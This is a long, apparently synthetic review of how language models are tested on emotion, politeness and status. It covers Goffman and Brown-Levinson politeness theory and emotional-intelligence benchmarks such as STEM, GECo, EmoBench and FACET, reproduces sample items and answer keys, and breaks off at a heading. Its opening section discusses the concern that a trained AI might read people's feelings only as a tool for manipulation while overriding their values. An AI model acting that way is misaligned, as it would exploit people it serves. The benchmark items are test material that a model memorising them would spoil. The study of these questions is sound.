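# Empirical tests of language models' grasp of emotion, etiquette and social standing

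## The worry, the values it concerns and what a test can show

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text. Researchers test them on mathematics, medicine and law, and also on social matters, such as what a person in a story feels, whether a remark is rude, and who should give way to whom. Feelings, good manners and high rank matter a great deal to people, but they exist only because people hold certain attitudes. Some people fear that an AI trained to achieve objective outcomes would not recognize such values and so would override them.

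Suppose a director presenting her company's results tells visiting clients that sales grew by 40 percent, and a junior analyst in the room knows that the figure is 14. He can interrupt, slide her a note so that she corrects herself, or tell her privately in the coffee break and leave her to raise it when the clients come back. All three get the right number to the clients before they go home, but most people in the room would care a good deal which one he picked. Interrupting embarrasses the director and probably the guests, who have to pretend they didn't notice. It also breaks a convention about correcting people in front of others, and it lowers her standing with people whose respect she needs to do her job.

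A system that scores only whether the clients leave with the right figure does not count the embarrassment, so it gives the interruption, the note and the quiet word the same score. If it also gives a small bonus for speed, the interruption scores highest.

### The argument behind the worry

Spelled out, the worry runs like this:

1. Training rewards a system for objective outcomes, such as a solved equation, a program that runs correctly or a corrected sales figure.
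2. A system learns only what serves the reward.
3. Feelings, manners and rank are not part of the rewarded outcome.
4. So the system will not see them, and where they stand in the way of the outcome it will override them.

Premise 1 fits a language model's training rather badly, except where the training rewards correct results, for example in mathematics or programming. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. The score is objective enough, since it measures how well the model predicts the next word, but the text is full of apologies, snubs and difficult bosses. A model with no information about how a snubbed guest behaves will do badly at predicting the next page of a novel. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's behaviour. Some of it relies on human preferences between answers, which tact can easily sway. Some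 of it relies on rewards for correct results, which developers use heavily for reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3. Something can serve the reward without being part of the rewarded outcome. A negotiator whose pay depends only on closing the deal still studies the other side's moods, and a competent swindler may read his victim's feelings better than the victim's friends do. So even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that the system "will not see" feelings, manners and rank. A different and in some ways worse conclusion might follow, that the system will see them as far as that is useful and attach no importance to them beyond that.

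It is also closer to what the best-known pessimists argue. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares trace human sympathy to a shortcut for predicting other people. Our primate ancestors needed to predict one another, and brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor's own brain resembled the others. So they evolved a way of pretending to be someone else. This pretence affects people's own feelings, which is why they wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI has no human body and no humanlike brain to start from, so it has to learn a model of people from scratch, as a model of something unlike itself.

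On this account, an AI that learns about human feelings from scratch could still predict, very accurately, that a stubbed toe hurts or that a humiliated director will be angry. It would lack the route by which modelling a feeling turns into caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in a human arm, since a robot arm has none and works perfectly well. They think it much more likely that an alien society would care about outsiders than that such care would spontaneously appear in an AI trained on synthetic challenges and predicting human text. The fact that models read a great many novels is therefore a decent reply to the worry that AI "will not see", but hardly any reply to the worry that it "will override".

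The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the concern as the fear that training produces a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high reward. It takes this fear seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability. Another of their arguments bears directly on testing. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review published the same day as their book, paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. If this is right, good manners in an ordinary test are weak evidence about a much more powerful system in a very different situation, though they are still good evidence about whether today's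 models recognize the values at all.

### Three senses of "not objective"

The argument leans on the phrase "not objective", which can mean at least three things here.

A value may be *mind-dependent*, meaning that it exists only because people hold certain attitudes, as with good manners and high rank. It may be *absent from the reward*, meaning that no part of the training score rises or falls with it. It may also be *not binding from every standpoint*, meaning that an agent with quite different values could ignore it without making a mistake in reasoning.

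Whether a value is mind-dependent is a separate question from whether the reward includes it. A hotel chain that trains a booking assistant on guests' satisfaction ratings has put something mind-dependent into the reward. Lead in a river is mind-independent, but if a factory upstream rewards its control system only for output, the score has no term for it. Any reward can leave things out, not only those meant to teach manners, although manners are easier to forget and harder to measure.

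*What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether human morality is in some deep sense better than that of the Kzinti, a science-fiction species whose ideal world contains hierarchies and duels to the death. It answers that "it is better in the sense that it is ours". Many philosophers would want a fuller justification. Even if the answer is right, humans still hold particular values, and a Kzin could learn what they are, just as a human reader learns about the duels.

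Premise 3 requires only that the values are absent from the reward. The fear that a system will override the values draws on the thought that they do not bind every agent, since if they did, a sufficiently clever system might reason its way to them. Mind-dependence alone supports neither point, but it makes the worry much more persuasive because "exists only in people's minds" sounds so much like "isn't really there".

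### Facts about what people value

The philosopher John Searle cleared up that confusion in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) by separating two senses of "objective" and "subjective", one for judgments and one for things. A judgment is *epistemically* objective when the facts settle it regardless of how anyone feels about the matter. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632" is epistemically objective, while "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is epistemically subjective. A thing is *ontologically* subjective when its existence depends on someone's mental states, as a pain depends on someone feeling it. Mountains are ontologically objective. The two distinctions are independent. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is a subjective judgment about objective things, and "I now have a pain in my lower back" is an objective judgment about a subjective thing.

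Searle uses the example of a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. Still, it isn't just Searle's opinion that it is a screwdriver. Social institutions have the same structure. In a later article, *Social Ontology* (2006), he contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a banknote, which works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. A directorship resembles the banknote. Nothing about the director's body makes her a director, but a visitor who takes her for the caterer is mistaken.

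Searle adds that the attitudes that sustain social facts do not themselves depend on observers. Being a screwdriver is relative to users, but regarding something as a screwdriver is an intrinsic feature of the person who does the regarding. In Searle's example, a God outside the world would see no screwdrivers, because intrinsically there aren't any, but would see people treating certain objects as screwdrivers. So even on the strictest reading of the worry's phrase "objective outcomes", where a system registers only what exists independently of its observers, the system could still register who esteems whom and what offends them. If it missed these facts, it would be missing part of the objective world.

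A test question about a value that is not itself objective can therefore have a right answer, provided the question is about what a particular group of people think. For example, there is no answer that everyone must accept to "Is it wrong to correct a director in front of guests?", but somebody could find out whether most of the staff at a particular firm would think it rude by asking them. Not every question of this kind has such a clear answer. Searle treats epistemic objectivity as a matter of degree, and some judgments about observer-relative features stay subjective ("the moon is beautiful tonight" is his example). A test's makers take its answer key, the set of answers marked as correct, from experts, from a theory or from what most people say. If half the staff would think the correction rude and half would not, a good key ought to record the split.

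Majority opinion is a sounder answer key for etiquette (conventions about proper behaviour in everyday situations) than for emotion. Searle argues that a thing has an observer-relative feature only if people take it to have that feature. Nothing is money, for example, unless people take it for money. Something similar holds for rudeness, so the members of a group have a special authority over what counts as rude among them. They have no such authority over what the director feels, and she may be privately relieved that someone caught the error. Relying on majority opinion is therefore a persistent difficulty for tests of *ability emotional intelligence*, which is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions as measured by tasks with scored answers rather than by self-reports.

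Even with a perfect answer key, a high score shows only that a model has information about what a group values, not that the group is right. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, appeals to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to argue that data about behaviour cannot entail conclusions about what anyone should do. That limit is tolerable here, since people can reasonably object to an AI disregarding their manners without first proving that their manners are correct.

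### Face, politeness and status

Much of the testing draws on older research into how people protect one another's standing in conversation. Its central term is *face*, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance others think he has taken in an encounter. Face is often a treasured personal possession, but Goffman describes it as on loan from society, which withdraws it from people who don't live up to it. To maintain face, people must show self-respect and consideration for the faces of others present. The result is a mutual acceptance that Goffman calls "working" rather than "real". People let one another's performances stand, partly by paying lip service to judgments they don't share, as the clients do when they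 pretend not to have noticed the interruption.

Goffman also says that keeping face is usually a condition of interaction, not its objective. People come to the meeting to buy or sell something, and they do it in ways that leave everyone's face intact. This is nearly the same as premise 3, put in sociological terms. A score that records whether the participants reached their objective leaves out the conditions under which they were willing to pursue it together.

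Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned the idea into a theory of polite speech in *Universals in language usage* (1978), a long study based on three unrelated languages. The book *Politeness* (1987) reissued the study with a new introduction. According to Wang's summary in *Face-threatening Acts* (2009), the theory holds that every speaker has a *positive face*, the desire to be liked, and a *negative face*, the desire to keep one's personal territory. Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. For example, a criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face by intruding on someone's territory.

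Speakers soften the threat in different ways. *Positive politeness* shows liking, agreement or closeness. The analyst might begin by telling the director how well the presentation is going. *Negative politeness* avoids imposing, typically with hedges and apologies. Teaching material from HEC Paris (2023) illustrates it with "I'm sorry to bother you, but could you pass me the salt?" A speaker can also go *off record* and remark that the salt is a long way away, which lets both sides act as if no one had made a request.

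How much softening an act needs depends, in the theory, on its weight:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $S$ is the speaker, $H$ the hearer and $x$ the act. $D$ is the social distance between them, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is the size of the imposition in their culture. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* gives a scale for $R$: borrowing a pen for a minute is a small imposition, borrowing a book for a week is a larger one, and borrowing a car is larger still.

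In this example, each term has an invented score from 1 to 5. The analyst asks a friend at the next desk to lend him her car: $D=1$, $P=2$, $R=5$, so $W=8$. He asks the director for a pen: $D=3$, $P=4$, $R=1$, so $W=8$. The formula implies that the two requests call for about equal care, which is a substantive and perhaps doubtful claim. If he corrects the director in front of clients, $D$ and $P$ are still 3 and 4, but $R$ is 5, so $W=12$. If she corrects him in the same room, $W$ is only 9, because his power over her is 1. The formula has no term for the audience, so the clients' presence has to be counted in $R$, although it is most of what makes the scene painful.

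Critics have raised other objections. Wang reports Sachiko Ide's view that the theory is less universal than Brown and Levinson claim, and adds a case of her own. One woman offers to change restaurants because her friend had been ill after her last hot pot, and the friend cheerfully declines. The theory classifies both the offer and the refusal as threats to face, but neither woman seems to have felt threatened. Grainger, in *We're Not In A Club Now*, observes that the formula reduces context to background variables that a speaker computes. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, go furthest. They hold that Brown and Levinson describe the softening of face threats in general, and that analysts shouldn't predict what is polite at all, because the people in the conversation settle that among themselves. Grading a model's replies by the formula therefore measures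 agreement with a theory that the director might disagree with.

The $P$ in the formula stands for power, which is only one meaning of "rank". *Status* is a person's rank in the esteem of others. People with status often have power and competence too, but not always. A retired founder may have high status in the firm but no power to dismiss anyone. The analyst, who is right about the sales figure, is more competent on this point than the director but has far less power and status. *Deference* is giving way to another person's judgement or wishes because of who they are. The analyst would also be deferring, and not admirably, if he came to doubt his own figure merely because a director contradicted it.

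### Representing a value, acting on it and giving it weight

"Does the model understand manners?" runs together three questions that call for different tests.

*Does the model represent the value?* A model represents a value if it has information about what people value that it can use, whatever the model itself pursues. The obvious test is a quiz in which researchers describe the meeting, ask how the director feels or whether her colleagues would call the interruption rude, and mark the answers against a key. They then compare the result with a human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same questions. Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns of activity that track an emotion. A quiz has a built-in weakness as evidence of anything more, because asking about rudeness draws the model's attention to it.

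*Does the model act on the value?* Acting on a value means behaving as it requires in a fitting situation without being told to, so the test must not reveal its purpose. A tester can ask the model to write the analyst's note to the director, without mentioning tact, and have people judge the note. A model could get every quiz question right and still write "Your growth figure is wrong." Text can also be polite without any knowledge behind it, as when an email template opens every message by hoping the recipient is well but contains no information about the recipient.

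Polite behaviour also doesn't show the motive behind it. Goffman compares the study of face-saving to the study of traffic rules, which reveals the code people follow as they cross one another's paths, but not where they are going or why they follow the code. A person may protect another's face out of affection, out of pride or because they feel the other has a right to it. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which, and it is no easier to tell when the behaviour comes from a language model.

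*Does the model give the value weight?* Giving a value weight means accepting some loss on another goal for its sake. A test can measure this only if the goals conflict, and in the meeting as described they barely do, since the analyst loses nothing by passing the note. They would conflict if the clients were about to sign and only an interruption could reach them in time. The test can then vary the stakes. Almost anyone would let a stated 40 percent pass if the true figure were 39.8, but most people would speak up if it were 14, whatever the speaker's rank. The point at which the model switches from staying silent to interrupting, and how far that point moves when the speaker is an intern instead of a director, give a rough measure of the weight it puts on face and on status.

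Human behavior does not provide a clear standard for such a test. Goffman quotes an old account of the British civil service in which a senior official explains, with some cynicism, how much a person's feelings count when the public interest requires that person's removal. A junior clerk's feelings need no regard, an Assistant Secretary's deserve careful consideration, within reason, and only "imperative public interest" outweighs a Permanent Secretary's. Few people would want a machine to copy this ranking. Spizzirri draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are irreducibly plural and have no common measure. If so, no single trade-off between accuracy and a director's dignity is correct, and researchers have to compare a model's trade-offs with those people make, or with those they say they want it to make.

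## Emotional intelligence tests designed for people

The tests psychologists use to measure ability emotional intelligence in people can also show whether a model represents what people feel. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six models. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the original validation studies.

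### The five tests

The University of Geneva's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, includes a sample item in which a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being congratulated for it. Test-takers must choose whether it would be most effective for Michael to argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague, or steal an idea back. According to the answer key, he should talk to his superior. That is decent advice in most offices, since resentment won't get Michael the credit and an argument may make him look difficult. But a test-taker could also choose this answer by ruling out three options that sound bad, without thinking much about Michael's situation. The item also omits details that would matter in a real case, such as whether his superior and the colleague are old friends.

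This item has the format of the *Situational Test of Emotion Management* (STEM), which consists of 44 short stories about people in distress, each with four possible actions. Its companion, the *Situational Test of Emotion Understanding* (STEU), has 42 items, most of which describe an event and offer five emotions. For example, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The *Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test* (GEMOK-Blends) has 20 longer stories that describe a character's thoughts, urges, facial expressions and physical reactions, such as a racing heart. The test-taker identifies which two emotions the character felt.

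The last two tests are parts of the *Geneva Emotional Competence Test* (GECo), which is set in the workplace. The Regulation part (28 stories) concerns one's own feelings. In one story, you have just finished a big project and your boss complains that you neglected everything else. You pick the two of four thoughts closest to what you would think. The Management part (20 stories) concerns other people's feelings. In one story, a colleague you like tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, and your next meeting starts in ten minutes. The five options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him the meeting is extremely important.

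### The scores

Schlegel and colleagues ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, using the original instructions. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The table shows the average percentage scores. It also includes scores for newer groups of people the researchers tested for the second half of their study, and the score expected from blind guessing, given the number of options.

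| Test | Six models | People, original validation | People, newer groups | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 78 | 52 | 69 (short form) | 25 |
| STEU | 78 | 60 | 63 (short form) | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85 | 67 | 68 | 20 |
| GECo Regulation | 86 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| GECo Management | 75 | 45 | 54 | 20 |
| Average | 81 | 56 | 62 | 27 |

The 56 percent comes from the earlier validation studies, whose participants were mostly students, although the press release says the researchers tested people "in parallel". The 52 percent on the STEM, for instance, is the average of 112 Australian undergraduates. The newer groups did better overall, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 19. On the STEM it narrows from 26 points to 9, although the newer group answered only 18 of the 44 items.

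Some of the original STEM gap may also come from differences in scoring. Schlegel and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong. The test's developers have instead given each option partial credit equal to the share of experts who chose it, so nobody can reach 100 percent unless the experts were unanimous. If the undergraduates' 52 percent was calculated that way, it understates how well they did.

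People score 54 to 56 percent on Regulation, close to what random picking would earn. Each story has two healthy thoughts and two unhealthy ones, and a test-taker who picks one of each gets half a point, so random picking earns 50 percent on average. The low scores are weak evidence that adults don't know how to handle their own moods, because the instructions ask what they *would* think, and a person who admits to brooding loses points. The Management part also asks what people would most likely do. A model has no experience of work to report, so it can pick the options that sound healthiest.

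Schlegel and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage of models, since people often perform below their best when they are tired or in a bad mood. That is reasonable, but it means the two GECo parts compare a model's best performance with what people usually do. On the other three tests, where both models and people look for the best answer, the models average 80 percent and the newer groups 67. These results suggest that models from around the end of 2024 beat the average person on these tests, but by rather less than the headline implies.

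Individual models scored between 76 percent (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 84 percent (ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3). ChatGPT-o1 is the most relevant to the worry because it is a reasoning model, and should have done badly if heavy training on rewards for correct results wiped out information about feelings. It beat ChatGPT-4 on four of the five tests. On the fifth, GECo Management, which tests responses to other people's distress, it scored 74 percent against ChatGPT-4's 82, a difference of fewer than two items on a 20-item test.

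The six models also agreed closely about which items were hard. Across 105 items, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all raters give identical scores, was 0.88. Models also tended to do better on the items that more people got right (r = 0.46). Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the stories in similar ways. That may be so, but models that learned from much the same text could also share mistakes, which makes six models weaker evidence than six independent test-takers. The study's significance tests count ten runs of each model as 60 test-takers in total. The averages are still informative, but the very large effect sizes (more than four standard deviations on the STEM) are unreliable.

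### A model that writes the exam

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first told it the right answers to the items it had missed, then had it write new stories, options and answer keys, for 105 items in all. To check that it hadn't just reworded the old stories, they had 434 people rate how similar the old and new stories were on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of the new stories scored 5 or higher against at least one original. In one such pair, one story is about a housemate who leaves a huge mess in the kitchen, and the other is about a roommate who leaves dirty dishes around the house.

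Five further studies, with 467 participants in total, compared the new tests with the originals. Each participant took both versions of one test, a vocabulary test and another emotional intelligence test. Schlegel and colleagues checked for statistical equivalence, which is stricter than failing to find a difference because it requires evidence that any difference lies within a small range set beforehand. The limits were 0.20 standard deviations for averages and 0.15 for correlations.

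Only difficulty passed. People averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on ChatGPT-4's versions. Six other properties did not pass, although the differences were small:

- clarity, which participants rated at 81.0 out of 100 for the originals and 82.1 for the new items;
- realism, at 79.6 and 80.8;
- variety, measured by how many piles participants made when they sorted the stories by content (6.9 and 6.4);
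- internal consistency, meaning how well single items go with the rest of the test (average correlations of 0.18 and 0.26);
- the correlation with vocabulary (0.24 and 0.14);
- the correlation with the other emotional intelligence test (0.32 and 0.24).

None of these differences exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper also reports that every confidence interval falls within half a standard deviation, but the interval it gives for internal consistency reaches 0.55.

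The result for difficulty is less impressive than it looks because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was far too easy, with people scoring 93 percent against 69 on the original, and its version of GEMOK-Blends was far too hard, at 47 percent against 68. The low GEMOK-Blends score is hard to interpret because ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key. If most people choose an answer that doesn't match the key, either the item is subtle or the model is wrong about what its own character feels, and the percentages don't show which.

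People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on the new version, with an average correlation of 0.46. That sounds modest for two tests that are supposed to measure the same skill, but short, noisy tests can't correlate much with anything. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two tests' reliabilities, the highest correlation to expect is roughly

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}$$

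For GECo Management, the two versions had reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.43, which puts the ceiling on their correlation at about 0.46. The observed correlation was 0.42, so the model's test measures nearly the same thing as the original. The match is poorer for GEMOK-Blends, where the correlation was 0.27 and the ceiling about 0.50. The formula is only a rough guide, and the two versions of the STEU correlated above their calculated ceiling.

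### Where the right answers come from

Alfonso is a fictional character, so nobody can ask him whether he is relieved. The test developers had to decide which answers were correct, and they did so in different ways.

*New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, the thesis that introduced the STEU and the STEM, bases the STEU's answer key on appraisal theory, according to which each emotion goes with a particular way of judging an event. Relief, for example, goes with judging that something unwelcome has gone away. One item is close to a definition of pride: "By their own actions, a person reaches a goal they wanted to reach." People in that situation usually do feel proud, but someone who hands in a dissertation after nine years may mostly feel tired. A correct answer therefore shows that the test-taker knows which emotion usually goes with a kind of event.

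GEMOK-Blends uses patterns of cues that researchers derived from theory and data. In one story, Rachel closes her eyes at a concert by her favourite band and wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "pleasure and interest". Choosing among these takes some insight into Rachel and a fine sense of how English speakers use the word "joy". A model that has learned to predict enormous amounts of English should be very good at judging how the word is used.

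Experts chose the most effective action for each STEM question, while the GECo's correct answers come from psychological theories of coping and conflict. In the GECo story about a complaining boss, one option is to think that you should have been better organized and worked on all your projects at once. This looks like self-blame, which the theory classes as unhealthy, but the boss's complaint might be fair. Such answer keys measure agreement with what psychologists recommend, which only partly matches what people feel and want. When people pick the recommended response to a colleague's distress only about half the time, they may be clumsy, or the recommendation may not suit them. Asking the colleagues would help determine which.

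*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced another kind of test, with 40 scenarios and four plausible emotions for each. The standard answer is the average of many participants' answers. This is more relevant to the worry because it measures how well a model predicts people in general. But a test-taker loses marks for noticing something that most participants overlooked.

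How much this matters depends on how far people disagree. In their survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that people who label emotions in text often disagree, so a model's answer may be a plausible reading and still count as wrong. The best answer can also depend on a person's circumstances. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) turned STEM items into requests for advice from users with different profiles, on the assumption that the correct answers should not vary with the user. That assumption seems safe for Alfonso's relief but less so for Michael, because going over a colleague's head is easier for some employees than for others. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that culture may matter too, since the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and an answer that counts as emotionally intelligent there may be inappropriate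 elsewhere.

The scores are still meaningful, because it would be hard for a model to agree with several quite different answer keys 81 percent of the time without a good deal of information about how people feel. But some of the 19 percent counted as errors may be mistakes in the key, and a difference of a few points between two models, or between a model and a group of people, could easily come from the key.

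### Memorized answers

A model might also score well because the test was in its training data. The full item lists of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online as supplements to journal articles, so training data drawn from much of the internet may well include them. The items of GECo Regulation are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues print only summaries.

This allows a crude check, because models that were mostly reciting should do better on the public tests than on GECo Regulation. Since the tests offer different numbers of options, the scores can be rescaled so that blind guessing is 0 percent and a perfect score is 100. The models then score 71 percent on the STEM, about 73 on the STEU, 81 on GEMOK-Blends and 72 on GECo Regulation. They do a little better on GEMOK-Blends, but about the same on the other two public tests as on GECo Regulation. The check is weak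 because copyrighted texts can still end up in training data and the tests differ in difficulty. Still, the models missed more than a fifth of the items on the STEM and the STEU, which is unlikely if they had memorized the answer keys.

The item-writing study also partly answers the concern about memorization, because a model can't write a new and mostly realistic exam just by remembering which letter was correct on an old one. But the model may still have learned the principles being tested from its training text, which surely includes textbooks that explain why dwelling on a setback is bad for you and why reframing it helps. Learning this from a book isn't cheating, and human students do it too, but that knowledge may fail when a story differs from the usual examples.

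### Stories that break the pattern

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *EmoBench* partly to catch this failure. They thought older question sets encouraged models to rely on frequent patterns, such as losing something and being sad. They wrote 400 questions by hand and tried to make the usual pattern misleading in the 200 that test understanding. In one, a teacher gives F as his *highest* mark because he thinks it stands for "Full", and you have just received an F. You should feel proud, but the models tended to answer "disappointment". In another, Susan bursts into tears over a job offer and her mother walks in. The models answered that the mother was delighted about the offer, though she hasn't heard about it yet.

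To get these questions right, the test-taker has to identify both the emotion and its cause. The other 200 test application, which means choosing the best thing to do or say. Sabour and colleagues admit that some of these still follow common patterns. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored 59.75 percent on understanding and 75.5 percent on application in English. Having models reason step by step made little difference. When they did, the models mostly went through the options one by one and seldom followed how the person's feelings changed during the story.

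People did better than the models. Sabour and colleagues recruited 48 participants online and gave each group a sample of 30 questions. They call the gap considerable, but also report that GPT-4 came close to the average participant, particularly on application.

EmoBench found models behind people in early 2024, and Schlegel's study found them ahead a year later. Much of the contrast probably comes from the questions rather than from progress in models, since both studies tested GPT-4, and ChatGPT-4 averaged 79 percent in Schlegel's, well above people. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, though, and their groups of people differed. A model can do very well on typical stories and still do poorly on stories written to be untypical.

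EmoBench's answer key for the application questions is also open to doubt, because it relies on four annotators who were all members of the research team. They divided points among the options, and their agreement was excellent (a kappa of 0.852, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Sabour and colleagues infer that most questions have an objectively correct answer. But they had also reworked questions in which two options seemed equally good, so the final set consists of cases on which a few colleagues agree. In one of them, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason they keep losing at video games. The models preferred an apology and a promise to improve, while the researchers favoured gentle humour. Most people would probably side with the researchers, but agreement among four colleagues doesn't show how many would.

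### Newer models

GPT-4's EmoBench scores are too old to describe current models, but researchers still use the test. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), for instance, trains models on synthetic examples in the same format. On the older human tests, at least one other study has found a result in the same direction as Schlegel's. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored above typical human levels on the STEU.

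More recent work tends to replace the old exams with harder ones. *CAREBench* (2026) has people and models explain in writing how a person judges an event, including whom the person holds accountable for it. When explaining why the event matters to the person, people score 0.186 on one measure of word overlap with reference answers, a GPT model 0.182 and a Claude model 0.175. The scores look about equal, but word overlap is a poor measure of insight because two perceptive people could describe the same quarrel in almost entirely different words.

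*PsycheMME* (2026), which tests social understanding in videos, offers more direct evidence on the suspicion that multiple choice inflates models' scores. On its questions about people's needs, Gemini 3.6 Flash leads Claude Opus 5 by 87 percent to 76 when the questions are not open-ended. On 35 open-ended questions, Claude leads by 79 percent to 57. Claude's lead may come partly from its longer answers, which are more likely to include the right point. Either way, a model's rank can depend on whether the test supplies the right answer for it to pick. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their stories have a clear structure, while feelings in real conversations are often ambiguous or only hinted at. Choosing an option is also only one of several skills, and *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) treats perception, cognition and interaction separately.

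### What a high score is evidence of

These tests show that models can represent what people feel in ordinary situations described in English. Models do this about as well as the average person, and probably better, though this is less certain for strange cases and other cultures. The claim that a system trained as these models were "will not see" this group of values is wrong.

In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, a critique written with funding from the AI company Inflection AI, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests should also reward responses that help people. In their view, someone who reads other people's feelings in order to exploit them is less emotionally intelligent than someone who uses the same skill for mutual benefit. This is a sensible guide to building products, but it is better to measure the skill and the concern for people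 separately when testing whether a system reads feelings well but cares nothing for them, which remains possible.

The tests also do not show whether a model acts on feelings unprompted, because they give it an emotional situation and a list of answers. The GECo story about the weeping colleague comes closest to measuring how much weight a model gives to feelings, because comforting him may make you late for a meeting. But the meeting is imaginary, so the model loses nothing by choosing to miss it.

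## Recognising an emotion compared with responding to it

A model that does well on multiple-choice tests may still respond badly to someone who is upset, because it has to write the reply itself. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* tests the same models on recognising emotions and on responding to them. Its test, FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), has 480 items in Chinese and English. Some have a correct answer, and the others require a reply to someone in the model's own words. The researchers tested nine models from 2025 and found that those best at recognising emotions often wrote poorly rated replies.

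### How FACET scores answers and replies

The 300 items with correct answers cover five tasks: naming an emotion that a speaker expresses openly, naming one that a speaker hides, predicting what someone will feel, picking the best action in an awkward situation, and rating suicide risk from 1 to 5. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

In the other items, a user describes something painful and the model writes a single reply. An AI judge compares it with another model's reply to the same message. There are five of these comparisons, on how well the reply matches the user's mood, shows understanding, draws the user out, helps the user cope and sounds natural. The researchers turn the results into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the result was a surprise. The gap between two ratings then predicts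 how often one player will beat the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

FACET's ratings move more after a decisive win than after a narrow one, so they don't translate into win rates in the usual way. In Chinese, for example, Doubao-seed-1.6 is rated 427 points above GPT-5. By the standard formula, GPT-5 should win about 8 percent of their comparisons, but it won 35 percent of those that weren't draws. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

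| Model | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | Rank for replies, Chinese | Accuracy, English (%) | Rank for replies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64.3 | 3 | 57.4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 9 | 53.8 | 8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 57.6 | 7 | 53.4 | 6 |
| Grok-4 | 57.5 | 8 | 47.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 4 | 44.0 | 2 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 54.2 | 1 | 49.7 | 5 |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8 | 2 | 46.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1 | 6 | 39.8 | 9 |
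| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 5 | 43.7 | 3 |

GPT-5 has the second-highest accuracy in both languages but ranks ninth and eighth for its replies. Kimi-k2 is well below it in accuracy but ranks second and first for its replies. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and replies is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, that could easily be chance, and a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The table is good evidence against a close link between the two skills, but not evidence that one impairs the other.

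GPT-5's English replies rank second for helping the user cope, behind Kimi-k2's, but last for matching the user's mood and for sounding natural. So its trouble in English seems to be mostly with tone.

### Hidden emotions

The nine models did worst on hidden emotions, where a speaker's words and feelings differ, as in sarcasm or face-saving politeness. None got more than 38.33 percent right in English.

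In one of these items, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", relying on his seniority and offering no specific suggestions. The junior colleague answers, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" According to the answer key, the junior colleague feels aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance". The researchers describe this as mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt, and they found the same mistake across models and in both languages. They suggest that people often write openly about feeling wronged but hide resistance behind hierarchy and good manners, which are hard to see in a dialogue without its context.

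The mistake would matter in an office, because the junior colleague's question is a challenge phrased as a request for help. Someone who hears only hurt might comfort him when he wants his critic to back down. But "grievance" is a defensible answer, since in ordinary English it means a complaint about unfair treatment, and he has one. The label means passive hurt only if it translates something like the Chinese *weiqu*, the feeling of being wronged and having to bear it in silence. A model that read the word in its English sense could have understood him quite well.

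### Why the accuracies are so low

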